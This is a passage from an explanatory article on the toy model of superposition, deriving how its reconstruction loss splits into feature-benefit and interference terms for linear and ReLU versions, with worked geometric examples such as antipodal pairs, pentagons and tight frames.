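# How the loss of a toy model of superposition splits into feature benefit and interference

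## What is the toy model, and what does its loss measure?

A toy model of superposition is a very small neural network trained to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then rebuild the original. Each number stands for a feature, a property that an input may or may not have, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or a mention of a particular person in a sentence. Superposition means storing more features than the shorter list has entries, along directions that overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to find out whether, and under what conditions, a network can do this.

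Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network computes by looking inside it. Superposition makes this harder because when features share dimensions, single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Nobody has the true list of features in a language model, so nobody can check directly whether two of them share a direction. The toy model allows this check because the experimenter chooses its features.

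### The inputs

An input is a vector x with n entries, and entry x_i is feature i. Each entry is independently set to zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly at random from [0,1]. S is the sparsity, and p = 1 − S is the activation probability, the chance that a feature is active (nonzero) on a given input. With 20 features and a high sparsity of S = 0.99, so that p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs are all zeros, 17% have one active feature, and fewer than 2% have two or more.

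Elhage and colleagues made the features sparse because features of real data seem to be sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. They call the uniform draw of active values arbitrary, and others have since changed it. For example, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) draw active values from 0 to 2 in *Emergent phases of superposition*.

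Features also differ in how much they matter. For a network that tells dog breeds apart, a feature for floppy ears is more useful than most other features. The toy model represents this by giving each feature i an importance I_i, a positive weight that the experimenter fixes in advance. Importance appears only in the loss and doesn't affect the inputs.

### The network and its loss

The first step multiplies the input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

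h = Wx = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

W_i is column i of the matrix, a vector in m-dimensional space. If only feature 3 is active, with value 0.8, then h is 0.8 times W_3. So W_i is the feature direction of feature i. If W_i is all zeros, the network has dropped feature i, because h doesn't depend on it.

The second step goes back up from m numbers to n with the same matrix, transposed, and adds a vector b of biases, one per feature. Elhage and colleagues compare two versions:

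Linear model: x' = W^T W x + b

ReLU model: x' = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. The two models differ in nothing else.

The LessWrong post *thoughts on toy models of superposition* gives an intuition for why the model reuses W to decode instead of learning a second matrix. If all the feature directions had length one and were at right angles to each other, W^T would undo W exactly. At most m directions can be at right angles to each other in m dimensions, but if the feature directions come close, W^T is close to the right decoder. Sharing the matrix also makes it clear which direction belongs to which feature. The bias supplies a constant guess for a dropped feature. In the ReLU model, a negative bias can also push small unwanted outputs below zero, so that the ReLU sets them to zero.

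Training adjusts W and b to make the following loss small:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The outer sum runs over the inputs and the inner sum over the features. The loss therefore measures reconstruction error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. The model's target is the input features themselves, rather than an image label or the next word.

When the model drops a feature, its best constant guess for that feature is the mean, p/2. The average squared error is then the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, which the loss multiplies by I_i. This variance is 0.083 at p = 1 and 0.0033 at p = 0.01. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss because a guess close to zero is nearly always right.

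### Reading W^T W

Both outputs depend on W only through the n-by-n matrix W^T W, so that is the thing to look at. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product W_i·W_j. On the diagonal this is the squared length of a feature direction, near 1 for a feature that the model stores fully and 0 for one that it drops. Off the diagonal it is the overlap of two features: zero when their directions are at right angles, positive when they lean the same way, negative when they point apart. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output for feature i is

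||W_i||² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part signal and the second interference. Interference is what the other active features contribute to the output for feature i. A linear model would reconstruct every input perfectly if W^T W were the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but that is impossible when W has fewer rows than columns.

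A second reason to plot W^T W instead of W is that rotating all the features together changes W but not W^T W. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features that lie along the two axes of a plane and rotates both by 45°. Each coordinate of h, or "neuron", now responds to both features, but their directions are still at right angles and the model has lost nothing. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove superposition, whereas a nonzero overlap between stored features shows that they interfere.

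Now a case with real overlap. Put three features in a plane (n = 3, m = 2) and give them directions of length one, 120° apart: W_1 = (1, 0), W_2 = (−0.5, 0.87) and W_3 = (−0.5, −0.87). The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so W^T W is

```
 1.0   −0.5   −0.5
−0.5    1.0   −0.5
−0.5   −0.5    1.0
```

If the input is x = (0.8, 0, 0) and all biases are zero, the hidden vector is h = 0.8 W_1 = (0.8, 0). When the model maps h back to the three features, feature 1 gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is correct. Features 2 and 3 get −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 each, although neither was active. The linear model outputs (0.8, −0.4, −0.4), so its loss is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 if every importance is 1. In the ReLU model, the ReLU sets both negative values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact.

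The alternative is to drop feature 3 and give the other two a dimension each. To compare the two arrangements, we can activate each feature alone, always at 0.8, and add up the losses. Dropping feature 3 causes an error only when that feature is active, for a total loss of 0.64. The 120° arrangement with a linear output totals 3 × 0.32 = 0.96. Shortening its three arrows lowers this to 0.64 at best, which ties with dropping feature 3. The linear model therefore gains nothing from overlap here, and *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves the same for any number of equally important features in a close variant of the model. With the ReLU, the 120° arrangement's total is zero, so representing the third feature adds no loss on these inputs.

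The loss stays at zero only while no two features are active at once. On x = (0.8, 0.8, 0), the ReLU model returns (0.4, 0.4, 0), a loss of 0.32. If all three features are active at the same value, the three arrows cancel and h = 0. No decoder can then tell this input from the all-zero input, as Shi and colleagues note.

### What training produces

Elhage and colleagues let training find the arrangement, in a model with n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i. The first feature is therefore nearly 900 times as important as the last. They trained a linear model and several ReLU models on data of different sparsity, then plotted W^T W and b for each. An interactive web page, *Toy Model of Superposition*, lets readers rerun the experiment at seven activation probabilities from 1 down to 0.001.

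The linear model stores the five most important features at right angles to each other and drops the other fifteen, whatever the sparsity. Its W^T W has five ones at the top of the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The bias is zero for the five stored features and equals the feature's mean for each of the others. All twenty features have the same variance, and the first five carry about 83% of the total importance. Storing them therefore removes about 83% of the loss that a model with nothing stored would have, and leaves about 17% at both p = 1 and p = 0.001.

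On dense data, with every feature active on every input, the ReLU model stores the same five features. As sparsity rises, it begins to store more than five. At first the most important features keep a dimension each, while less important ones are stored in antipodal pairs, two features along exactly opposite directions in one dimension. Their overlap is −1, so when one feature is active it makes the other's output negative, and the ReLU sets that output to zero, as in the 120° example. At high sparsity the model stores still more features, and none has a dimension to itself. Some overlaps are then positive, and many biases are negative.

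Elhage and colleagues computed two numbers for each feature. The length ||W_i|| shows whether the model stores feature i. The sum over all other features j of (Ŵ_i·W_j)², where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, shows how much the other features overlap with its direction. That sum is 0 for a feature with its own dimension, 0.5 in the 120° arrangement and 1 in an antipodal pair of unit length. When the sum is 1 or more, the other features together can activate the direction as strongly as feature i itself.

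A smaller version of the experiment, with five features in a plane, is easier to picture. On dense data, the two most important features sit at right angles and the other three are missing. At 80% sparsity, four features form two antipodal pairs. At 90%, all five are present and form a pentagon. Neighbouring unit vectors in a regular pentagon have an overlap of about 0.31, so a feature active at 0.8 leaks 0.25 into the output of each neighbour. The ReLU doesn't remove this leak because it is positive, which is why the biases are negative. A bias of −0.25 would remove the leak but would also subtract 0.25 from the correct output.

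A larger model, with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importances of 0.9^i, gave what Elhage and colleagues describe as essentially a rescaled version of these results. In comments published with the paper, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI report that they independently reproduced the basic plots, the OpenAI pair with "very little fuss".

The plots don't show why the ReLU model behaves this way. Dropping a feature adds less to the loss when the data is sparse, yet the model stops dropping features on sparse data. The loss from interference between stored features must therefore fall even faster as sparsity increases. It is also surprising that features with little weight in the loss start to share dimensions while the most important ones keep their own. Both observations depend on whether storing one more feature lowers the loss by more than the added interference raises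 it, which training settles separately for each feature.

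## How does the loss of the linear model split into two terms?

The loss of the linear model splits exactly into two terms, one that penalizes storing features poorly or not at all and one that penalizes interference between them. The derivation is a few lines of algebra and assumes only that the features are independent, as they are in the toy data.

### The derivation

Start with the error on feature i, which is its true value minus the output of the linear model:

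x_i − x'_i = (1 − ||W_i||²) x_i − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j − b_i

The first part is the share of feature i that the model does not reproduce. The sum is the interference from the other features.

The loss squares this error and averages over inputs. (Averaging instead of adding up rescales the loss and leaves its minimum where it was.) For any random quantity, the average of the square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The bias is a constant, so it shifts the mean of the error without touching the variance, and the best bias makes the mean error zero. If μ_i is the mean of feature i, that bias is

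b_i = (1 − ||W_i||²) μ_i − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) μ_j

This formula reproduces the biases in the trained linear model of Elhage and colleagues. With this bias, as Prieto and colleagues point out, the linear model in effect works on centred features, x_i − μ_i in place of x_i:

x_i − x'_i = (1 − ||W_i||²)(x_i − μ_i) − Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)(x_j − μ_j)

Squaring the right-hand side gives squares such as (x_i − μ_i)² and mixed products such as (x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j). The mixed products average to zero because the features are independent. Each square averages to the variance of its feature, v_i. What remains is

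average of (x_i − x'_i)² = v_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{j≠i} v_j (W_i·W_j)²

The last step is to multiply by the importance I_i and add up over all features. Swapping the names i and j in the second sum, so that i is always the feature that leaks, gives the decomposition:

L = Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j v_i (W_j·W_i)²

The first sum is the feature-benefit term and the second is the interference term. The second sum runs over ordered pairs, so each pair of features appears twice, once for each feature's interference with the other.

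The equation is exact when each bias b_i has its best value, b_i*. Any other bias adds a third term, Σ_i I_i (b_i − b_i*)². For three features arranged at 120° with all biases at zero, this term is six times the sum of the other two when p = 1, but only about 1.5% of that sum when p = 0.01. The derivation assumes that the features are independent, but the mixed products vanish as long as the features are uncorrelated. For correlated features the mixed products remain, and Shi and colleagues give a formula that includes them.

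The 120° arrangement also lets us check the result. With unit lengths and importances of 1, the feature-benefit term is zero, and the six ordered pairs each contribute 0.25v, so the loss is 1.5v. If the model instead drops one feature and gives the other two a dimension each, the loss is v. Activating the features one at a time gave 0.96 for the first arrangement and 0.64 for the second, the same ratio.

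### Where the published formula comes from

Elhage and colleagues print the formula without the variances:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)²

If every feature has the same variance v, the exact loss is v times the right-hand side, so the same W minimizes both and the "~" is harmless. With unequal variances, the two formulas can have their minima at different W. For example, suppose a model has one dimension and two features, one with importance 1 that is active on 1% of inputs and one with importance 0.1 that is active on half of them. The model should store the first according to the published formula. But in the exact formula, dropping the first adds 0.0033 to the loss and dropping the second adds 0.0104, so the model should store the second.

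The formula builds on a study of how linear networks learn. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyses networks with a hidden layer and no activation function. Its basic network has one weight matrix into the hidden layer and a separate one out of it, and learns by gradient descent on the squared error. The paper assumes whitened inputs, meaning they are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so the network can learn only from the correlations between inputs and targets.

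Saxe and colleagues break these correlations into modes. A mode is a pattern in the input together with the output pattern that goes with it, and its strength s_α measures how strongly the two are related. Let a_α be the weights from input pattern α into the hidden layer, and c_α the weights from the hidden layer to output pattern α. Training then goes downhill on the energy function

E = (1/2τ) [ Σ_α (s_α − a_α·c_α)² + Σ_{α≠β} (a_α·c_β)² ]

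where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The two sums already have the shape of the toy model's loss. The first is small when the network reproduces each mode at its proper strength, and the second is small when no input pattern spills into the output pattern of another mode.

In the toy model, the target is the input itself, so each feature can serve as a mode and all strengths are 1. The decoder reuses the encoder's weights, so a_i and c_i are both W_i. The product a_i·c_i becomes ||W_i||², and a_i·c_j becomes the overlap W_i·W_j. Elhage and colleagues set up the model this way and weighted each output's error by its importance. For this formula they also left out the bias and assumed Gaussian inputs, which are not sparse. The derivation above uses only the means and variances of the features, so the same formula holds for sparse features once the bias and the variances are put back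 in.

### What each term measures

"Feature benefit" is a misleading name for the first term, because the term adds to the loss and lower is better. A dropped feature contributes I_i v_i. This contribution falls as the feature's direction gets longer, reaches zero at length one and rises again beyond that. The benefit is the size of the fall, three quarters of which has happened by a squared length of 0.5.

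When feature i leaks into the output for feature j, it adds I_j v_i (W_j·W_i)² to the interference term. The squared dot product is weighted by the importance of feature j, because the error is in its reconstruction, and by the variance of feature i, because its activity causes the error.

Although the overlap of two features is the same from either side, the leaks in the two directions can add very different amounts to the loss. Suppose feature 1 has importance 10 and is active on 1% of inputs, feature 2 has importance 1 and is active on half of them, and their overlap is −0.5. The leak from feature 2 into feature 1 adds 10 × 0.104 × 0.25, or 0.26. The leak the other way adds 1 × 0.0033 × 0.25, or 0.0008, about 315 times less. Leaks into an important, rare feature therefore add much more to the loss than leaks out of it.

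The interference term squares the overlap between two features, so the sign of the overlap makes no difference. In the linear model, two features in an antipodal pair interfere with each other exactly as much as two features that point in the same direction, but adding a ReLU breaks this symmetry.

### Why sparsity cannot change the best arrangement

In the toy data, all features have the same variance, so it factors out of both terms:

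L = (p/3 − p²/4) × [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j·W_i)² ]

Changing the sparsity multiplies the loss of every arrangement of directions by the same factor, so it can't change which arrangement has the lowest loss. The linear model of Elhage and colleagues therefore stores the same five features at every sparsity.

In a linear model, a single active feature is enough to cause interference, because it leaks into the outputs of features that should be zero. Rare features therefore still interfere, even though they are hardly ever active together. Making every feature ten times rarer makes both these leaks and the errors from dropped features about ten times rarer, so the two loss terms shrink by about the same factor.

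Sparsity does affect how long training takes. The gradient shrinks along with the loss, and the variance is 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 1, so plain gradient descent with the same learning rate needs about 250 times as many steps. Elhage and colleagues accordingly say that the linear solution doesn't depend on sparsity "if optimized well enough".

### The gradient as a pull and a push

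The direction in which gradient descent moves W_i also has two parts. With the bias at its best value, it is

−∂L/∂W_i = 4 I_i v_i (1 − ||W_i||²) W_i − 2 Σ_{j≠i} (I_j v_i + I_i v_j)(W_i·W_j) W_j

The first part points along W_i, lengthening it if its length is below one and shortening it if its length is above one. The second part is a push from every direction that overlaps with W_i. The push is away from W_j if their overlap is positive and towards W_j if it is negative. Either way, it moves the two directions towards a right angle, where the push becomes zero. Its strength depends on both the leak from i into j and the leak from j into i. Saxe and colleagues describe the same forces in their network as cooperation within a mode and competition between modes.

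The balance between pull and push decides which features survive. Suppose that all variances equal v and that m features already fill the m dimensions, at length one and at right angles. Give a dropped feature k a tiny direction along W_j, one of the directions in use. The pull lengthens the tiny vector at a rate of 4v I_k. The push shortens it at a rate of 2v (I_j + I_k). The difference is

2v (I_k − I_j)

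If a new feature is given a small weight in a dimension that another feature already occupies, that weight grows only if the new feature is the more important of the two. If it is less important, its weight shrinks back to zero. If the two are equally important, the effects of feature benefit and interference on the weight cancel.

With 20 features and five dimensions, there are 15,504 ways to choose which five features to store. The gradient is zero at each of them, but any choice that leaves out a feature more important than one it stores is unstable, because any small weight on the missing feature grows during training. Saxe and colleagues report the same for their network, where only the strongest modes survive and the loss has no local minimum other than the best one.

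### The least possible interference

The gradient shows how the loss changes near an arrangement that already gives each stored feature its own dimension. A quite different arrangement, with all the features spread out as evenly as possible, might still have a lower loss. To rule this out, we need to know how small the interference can be when n unit vectors share m dimensions.

Lloyd Welch found the answer in 1974. The squared overlaps always satisfy

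Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)² ≥ n(n − m)/m

*Three proofs of the Benedetto-Fickus theorem* (Mixon, Needham and colleagues, 2021) gives a two-line proof. The squared entries of WW^T − (n/m)I, where I is the m-by-m identity matrix, have a nonnegative sum. The diagonal of WW^T adds up to n for unit directions, so this sum expands to the total of all squared inner products minus n²/m. That total is therefore at least n²/m. Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, and removing these n terms leaves at least n²/m − n, or n(n − m)/m, for the squared inner products between different directions.

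The total reaches this minimum exactly when WW^T equals n/m times the identity, so that the directions cover the space evenly. Such a set is called a unit norm tight frame. The three directions at 120° and the regular pentagon are both examples. The overlaps in a tight frame don't have to be equal. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) uses the term "equiangular" only for frames whose overlaps all have the same size. The three directions at 120° are equiangular because every pair has an overlap of −0.5, but in the pentagon neighbours have an overlap of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81. Combining a pair at right angles with three directions at 120° in the same plane gives different overlaps from the pentagon's, but the squares add up to the same total.

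In 2003 John Benedetto and Matthew Fickus studied the sum of all squared inner products as a kind of energy, which they named the frame potential. They proved that every local minimum is also a global one, which is unusual. For the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges on a sphere arrange themselves to minimize energy, Mixon and colleagues note what appear to be exponentially many local minima that are not global. In the linear model, then, interference stays high because even the best arrangement of unit directions can't lower it past the Welch minimum, not because training gets stuck in a bad arrangement.

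### Five features in two dimensions

With n = 5 and m = 2, the minimum is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The table compares several arrangements, with every importance set to 1 and losses in units of the variance v.

| Arrangement | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two antipodal pairs at right angles, one dropped | 1 | 4 | 5 |
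| Pentagon, unit length | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Pentagon, squared length 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |

The full-size pentagon has no feature-benefit loss, but its total loss is the highest in the table, higher even than storing nothing. Two antipodal pairs have the same total loss as storing nothing, even though they store four of the five features.

If every direction in the pentagon has squared length q, the feature-benefit term is 5(1 − q)² and the interference term is 7.5q². Shrinking the pentagon slightly from q = 1 lowers the loss because the interference term falls much more than the feature-benefit term rises. The loss is lowest at q = 0.4, where the terms are 1.8 and 1.2. Their sum is 3, the same loss as storing two features and dropping three. In general, the best squared length for a tight frame is m/n, which gives a loss of n − m, the same as dropping n − m features.

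In the pentagon, the pull and the push also balance at a squared length of 0.4. The pushes on W_i from the other four vectors add up to a force straight back along W_i, so they can shorten it but not turn it. At unit length the pull is zero, so the push shortens all five vectors.

A linear decoder with its own weights, instead of W reused, could lower the full-size pentagon's loss from 7.5 to 3, but no further. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance and importance, every linear decoder leaves a loss of at least n − m, whatever directions the encoder uses.

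### Unequal features

An argument from linear algebra covers all importances and variances at once. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared entries of W^T W minus the identity, where the entry in row j and column i has weight I_j v_i. Multiplying each row j by √I_j and each column i by √v_i absorbs the weights into the entries, so the loss becomes the squared distance between two matrices. One is fixed and diagonal, with entries √(I_i v_i). The other is W^T W with the same scaling, and it has rank at most m because the model computes its output from only m numbers.

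In 1936, Carl Eckart and Gale Young published a theorem that identifies the closest matrix of rank m to a given matrix. For a diagonal matrix, the closest one keeps the m largest entries and replaces the others with zero. The toy model can do this by giving a dimension each to the m features with the largest I_i v_i and dropping the rest. The lowest possible loss is therefore the sum of I_i v_i over the n − m dropped features. This is the precise sense in which linear models perform principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Here, variation is weighted by importance.

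Sharing a direction can therefore give the same loss as dropping a feature, but only among features with equal I_i v_i at the border between stored and dropped. When all features are alike, as in the pentagon example, the linear model has many equally good solutions, most with overlapping directions. Any overlap in a trained linear model then depends on where training started and does not lower the loss. When the m-th largest I_i v_i is greater than the next one, the best solution is unique up to rotation and has no overlap. This is the case in the experiment with importances 0.7^i, since the fifth feature is clearly more important than the sixth.

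## What happens to the two terms when a ReLU is added and inputs are sparse?

A ReLU on the output removes negative interference on inactive features but leaves positive interference. How much this helps the model depends on how often several features are active at once, so Elhage and colleagues group the inputs by their number of active features.

### The expansion

The probability that one particular set of k features is active and the other n − k are zero is p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The average loss is therefore

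L = Σ_k p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) L_k

L_k is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features, averaged over the values of those features and summed over all sets of k features. There is one such set for k = 0, n for k = 1 and n(n − 1)/2 for k = 2. The expansion is exact at any sparsity.

When no feature is active, the output for feature i is ReLU(b_i) and should be zero:

L_0 = Σ_i I_i max(0, b_i)²

L_0 penalizes positive biases. When np is small, most inputs are all zeros, so L_0 has a large weight and keeps positive biases close to zero.

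When only feature i is active, with value x, the loss has two parts:

L_1 = Σ_i I_i ∫₀¹ (x − ReLU(||W_i||² x + b_i))² dx + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ∫₀¹ ReLU((W_i·W_j) x + b_j)² dx

The integrals in the first sum measure how badly the model reconstructs the active feature, and those in the second measure how much that feature leaks into the outputs of inactive features. The two sums are again a feature-benefit term and an interference term. The split is clean because no output contains both a signal and a leak.

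If all biases are zero, every integrand is a constant times x², and the average of x² is 1/3. This gives the one-active loss at zero bias:

L_1 = ⅓ [ Σ_i I_i (1 − ||W_i||²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j max(0, W_i·W_j)² ]

For rare features the variance is close to p/3, so this is almost the exact formula for the linear model, except that max(0, W_i·W_j) replaces W_i·W_j.

Negative overlap therefore adds nothing to the interference term on these inputs, but positive overlap does. A negative bias can cancel a small positive overlap, but it also erases weak feature values and makes stronger ones come out too small, unless the feature direction gets longer to compensate.

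The table again uses five equally important features in two dimensions. A loss of 1 is the loss from dropping one feature with a bias of zero.

| Arrangement | Linear model, total | ReLU, feature-benefit term | ReLU, interference term | ReLU, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three dropped | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Two antipodal pairs, one dropped | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pentagon, unit length, zero bias | 7.5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
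| Pentagon, unit length, bias −0.1 | 7.5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Pentagon, best length and bias | 14.8 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The linear column uses the linear model's best bias throughout. Adding the ReLU reverses the order of the arrangements, so the pentagon is now the best instead of the worst. Most of the pentagon's interference in the linear model came from pairs of non-neighbouring features, whose overlap of −0.81 no longer matters. A bias of −0.1 removes more than two thirds of the remaining interference and increases the feature-benefit term by a smaller amount.

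### The one-active loss in closed form

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the integrals for any directions and biases. Their inputs have exactly one active feature, which is equally likely to be any of the n, with a value drawn uniformly from [0,1]. All importances are 1. The average loss per input is then L_1/n, and they write it as

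L_1/n = (1/3n) Σ_i H_i

Let a stand for the squared length ||W_i||². If the bias b_i lies between −a and 0, and feature i is not dropped, then

H_i = (1 − a)² − 3(1 − a) b_i + 3b_i² + b_i³/a² + b_i³/a + Σ_j (W_i·W_j + b_i)³ / (W_i·W_j)

The sum runs over the other features j whose overlap with feature i is greater than −b_i, since the bias completely cancels smaller overlaps. The part before the sum is the error in feature i itself. If the bias is below −a, the output stays at zero even when the feature is active, so this error is 1, the same as for a dropped feature with a bias of zero. Chen and colleagues give a separate expression for positive biases.

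In two dimensions, regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero, if their lengths and biases have the right values. With six features, the pentagon, which drops one feature, has a loss of 0.06874, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819. Multiplying by 18 converts these losses to the units of the table above, giving 1.24 and 0.87. The dropped feature accounts for 1 of the pentagon's 1.24.

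The next table splits each polygon's loss into feature benefit and interference, using the lengths and biases that Chen and colleagues found. Each row covers only the features that its polygon stores.

| Features stored | Length | Bias | Output is zero for values below | Feature-benefit term | Interference term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
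| 6 | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 1.45 | −0.97 | 0.46 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 1.55 | −1.29 | 0.54 | 2.13 | 0.64 | 2.77 |

In every polygon with more than four corners, the feature-benefit term is larger than the interference term, even though crowding causes all of the loss, because the model has turned most of the interference into distortion of the active feature's own output. In the hexagon, a feature active at x gives an output of 1.74x − 0.62 after the ReLU, except that the output is zero up to x = 0.35. It is too low up to about x = 0.83 and too high above that. The interference term alone therefore underestimates the loss from storing a sixth feature.

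The gain from storing another feature also shrinks as the polygon grows. Dropping a feature adds 1 to the loss, while storing it as a fifth, sixth or seventh corner adds 0.24, 0.63 or 0.88 compared with the previous polygon. An eighth corner adds 1.02, slightly more than leaving the feature out, so the heptagon is the largest of these regular polygons worth using in two dimensions, however rare the features are.

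The data of Chen and colleagues has no all-zero inputs, and each feature has mean 1/(2n). The best positive bias for a dropped feature equals this mean. With six features, this bias lowers the pentagon's loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180. The gain depends on the absence of all-zero inputs. In the original toy data, which includes them, the mean is p/2, so the gain disappears as features get rarer.

Chen and colleagues also trained models with six features, starting near the square. The training loss stayed flat for long stretches at values matching those of the critical points, then dropped suddenly. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, but none went on to the hexagon, whose loss is 30% lower than the pentagon's. So the formula gives the loss levels at which training pauses, but training doesn't necessarily reach the lowest one.

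### How the price of a negative bias depends on the data

Elhage and colleagues also print a shorter form of L_1, in which the active feature always has the value 1:

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(||W_i||² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j + b_j)²

The shorter form looks more like the linear formula, but it does not show the distortion. Suppose the largest cosine between any two feature directions is c > 0, every direction has squared length 1/(1 − c), and every bias is −c/(1 − c). When a single feature is active with value 1, the output is exactly 1 for that feature and 0 for all others. The shorter form is therefore zero for any number of features in a plane, as long as no two share a direction.

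In a LessWrong post on the same six-feature model, Neubauer and Assis used inputs whose entries are all 0 or 1. Their best arrangement in the sparse limit is a hexagon with lengths of √2 and biases of −1, which is this recipe with c = 0.5. They say Chen's explanation for its absence from the 2023 paper is that the loss is not smooth at that point. The difference in inputs is a more important reason. When values are drawn uniformly from [0,1], the formula of Chen and colleagues gives this hexagon a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.048 for theirs, because it outputs 0 for every value below 0.5.

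*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports the same kind of distortion in related small models. When one feature was active at a low value, the trained models output zero, because a small value was more likely to be interference than a real signal. Models trained on rarer features had a lower threshold for responding, and their outputs for strong signals were more accurate. In the pentagon, some threshold remains at any sparsity, because a single active feature is enough to cause a positive leak.

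Some other activation functions can remove weak interference without subtracting from strong signals. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the expansion to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to recover features from another model's hidden vectors. In the sparse limit, their loss is also zero when no overlap is positive. According to the paper, two alternatives to the ReLU can recover features despite positive overlap. TopK keeps only the k largest outputs, and JumpReLU sets outputs below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

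### Charges on a sphere

Suppose all importances are equal, all biases are zero, and a fixed number of features have directions of length one while the rest are dropped. The feature-benefit term is then constant, so minimizing L_1 means placing points on a sphere to minimize the sum of max(0, W_i·W_j)². Elhage and colleagues compare this with the Thomson problem of arranging electric charges on a sphere.

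The Thomson problem is named after the physicist J. J. Thomson and comes from his atomic model. That model is long obsolete, but the problem is still open, according to *Exploring the energy landscape of the Thomson problem* (2025). *On the global minimum of the classical potential energy for clusters* (2023) describes a generalized version, with spheres in any number of dimensions and other laws of repulsion. The toy model's sphere is in m-dimensional space, and its law of repulsion is unusual.

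Two charges at distance r have an energy proportional to 1/r, so they repel each other at every distance, and the energy grows without limit as they approach. Two feature directions of length one at distance r have an overlap of 1 − r²/2. Their energy is the square of this overlap up to r = √2, where they are at right angles, and zero beyond, so features more than 90° apart don't repel each other. Three charges on a circle have a single best arrangement, the equilateral triangle, but three features in a plane have an L_1 of zero in every arrangement where the angles between them are all at least 90°.

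Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, points out that a negative bias removes the effect of small overlaps, so the largest overlap matters more than the average one. This is closer to the Tammes problem, which asks how to place points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. The recipe with squared lengths of 1/(1 − c) outputs zero for all input values below c, so spreading the directions to reduce the largest cosine also preserves more of each signal.

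The analogy helps in guessing which shapes will appear in trained models and explains why those shapes tend to be symmetrical. It holds only for features of equal importance and inputs with one active feature.

### Two active features

Elhage and colleagues leave the terms beyond L_1 to the reader. For two active features i and j, the loss is the average over x_i and x_j of

I_i (x_i − ReLU(||W_i||² x_i + (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i))²
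+ I_j (x_j − ReLU(||W_j||² x_j + (W_i·W_j) x_i + b_j))²
+ Σ_{k≠i,j} I_k ReLU((W_k·W_i) x_i + (W_k·W_j) x_j + b_k)²

and L_2 adds this up over all pairs.

The last line covers the inactive features, whose outputs now receive two leaks that add up before the ReLU. Suppose the features form a pentagon of unit vectors, and both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at 1. Each neighbour leaks 0.31, for a total of 0.62. A bias of −0.31 would cancel either leak alone, but here it leaves 0.31. If one neighbour and one of the distant features are active instead, the sum is 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5, which the ReLU sets to zero.

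Suppose two features are active with values x and y. Their directions have length one and an overlap of −c, where c is between 0 and 1, and the biases are zero. The output for the first feature is ReLU(x − cy). If cy is smaller than x, the output is too low by cy. Otherwise the output is zero, which is too low by x. The error is therefore the smaller of x and cy.

To average its square, fix y and integrate over x. Values of x below cy contribute (cy)³/3, and the rest contribute (1 − cy)(cy)². Together this is c²y² − ⅔c³y³, and averaging over y gives the mean squared error of each active output:

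c²/3 − c³/6

For an antipodal pair, the overlap has size c = 1 and the error is 1/6 for each feature. For two features at 120°, c is 0.5 and the error is 0.0625 for each. A positive overlap of size c gives an error of c²/3, or 0.083 at c = 0.5. Negative overlap still causes less error than positive overlap of the same size, but the error is no longer zero.

### Why the split is no longer unique

In this example, neither term of L_1 contains the error that appears when both features are active. When only one feature is active, the model reconstructs it perfectly, and the ReLU sets its negative leak to zero. The error arises only because the signal and the leak enter the same ReLU.

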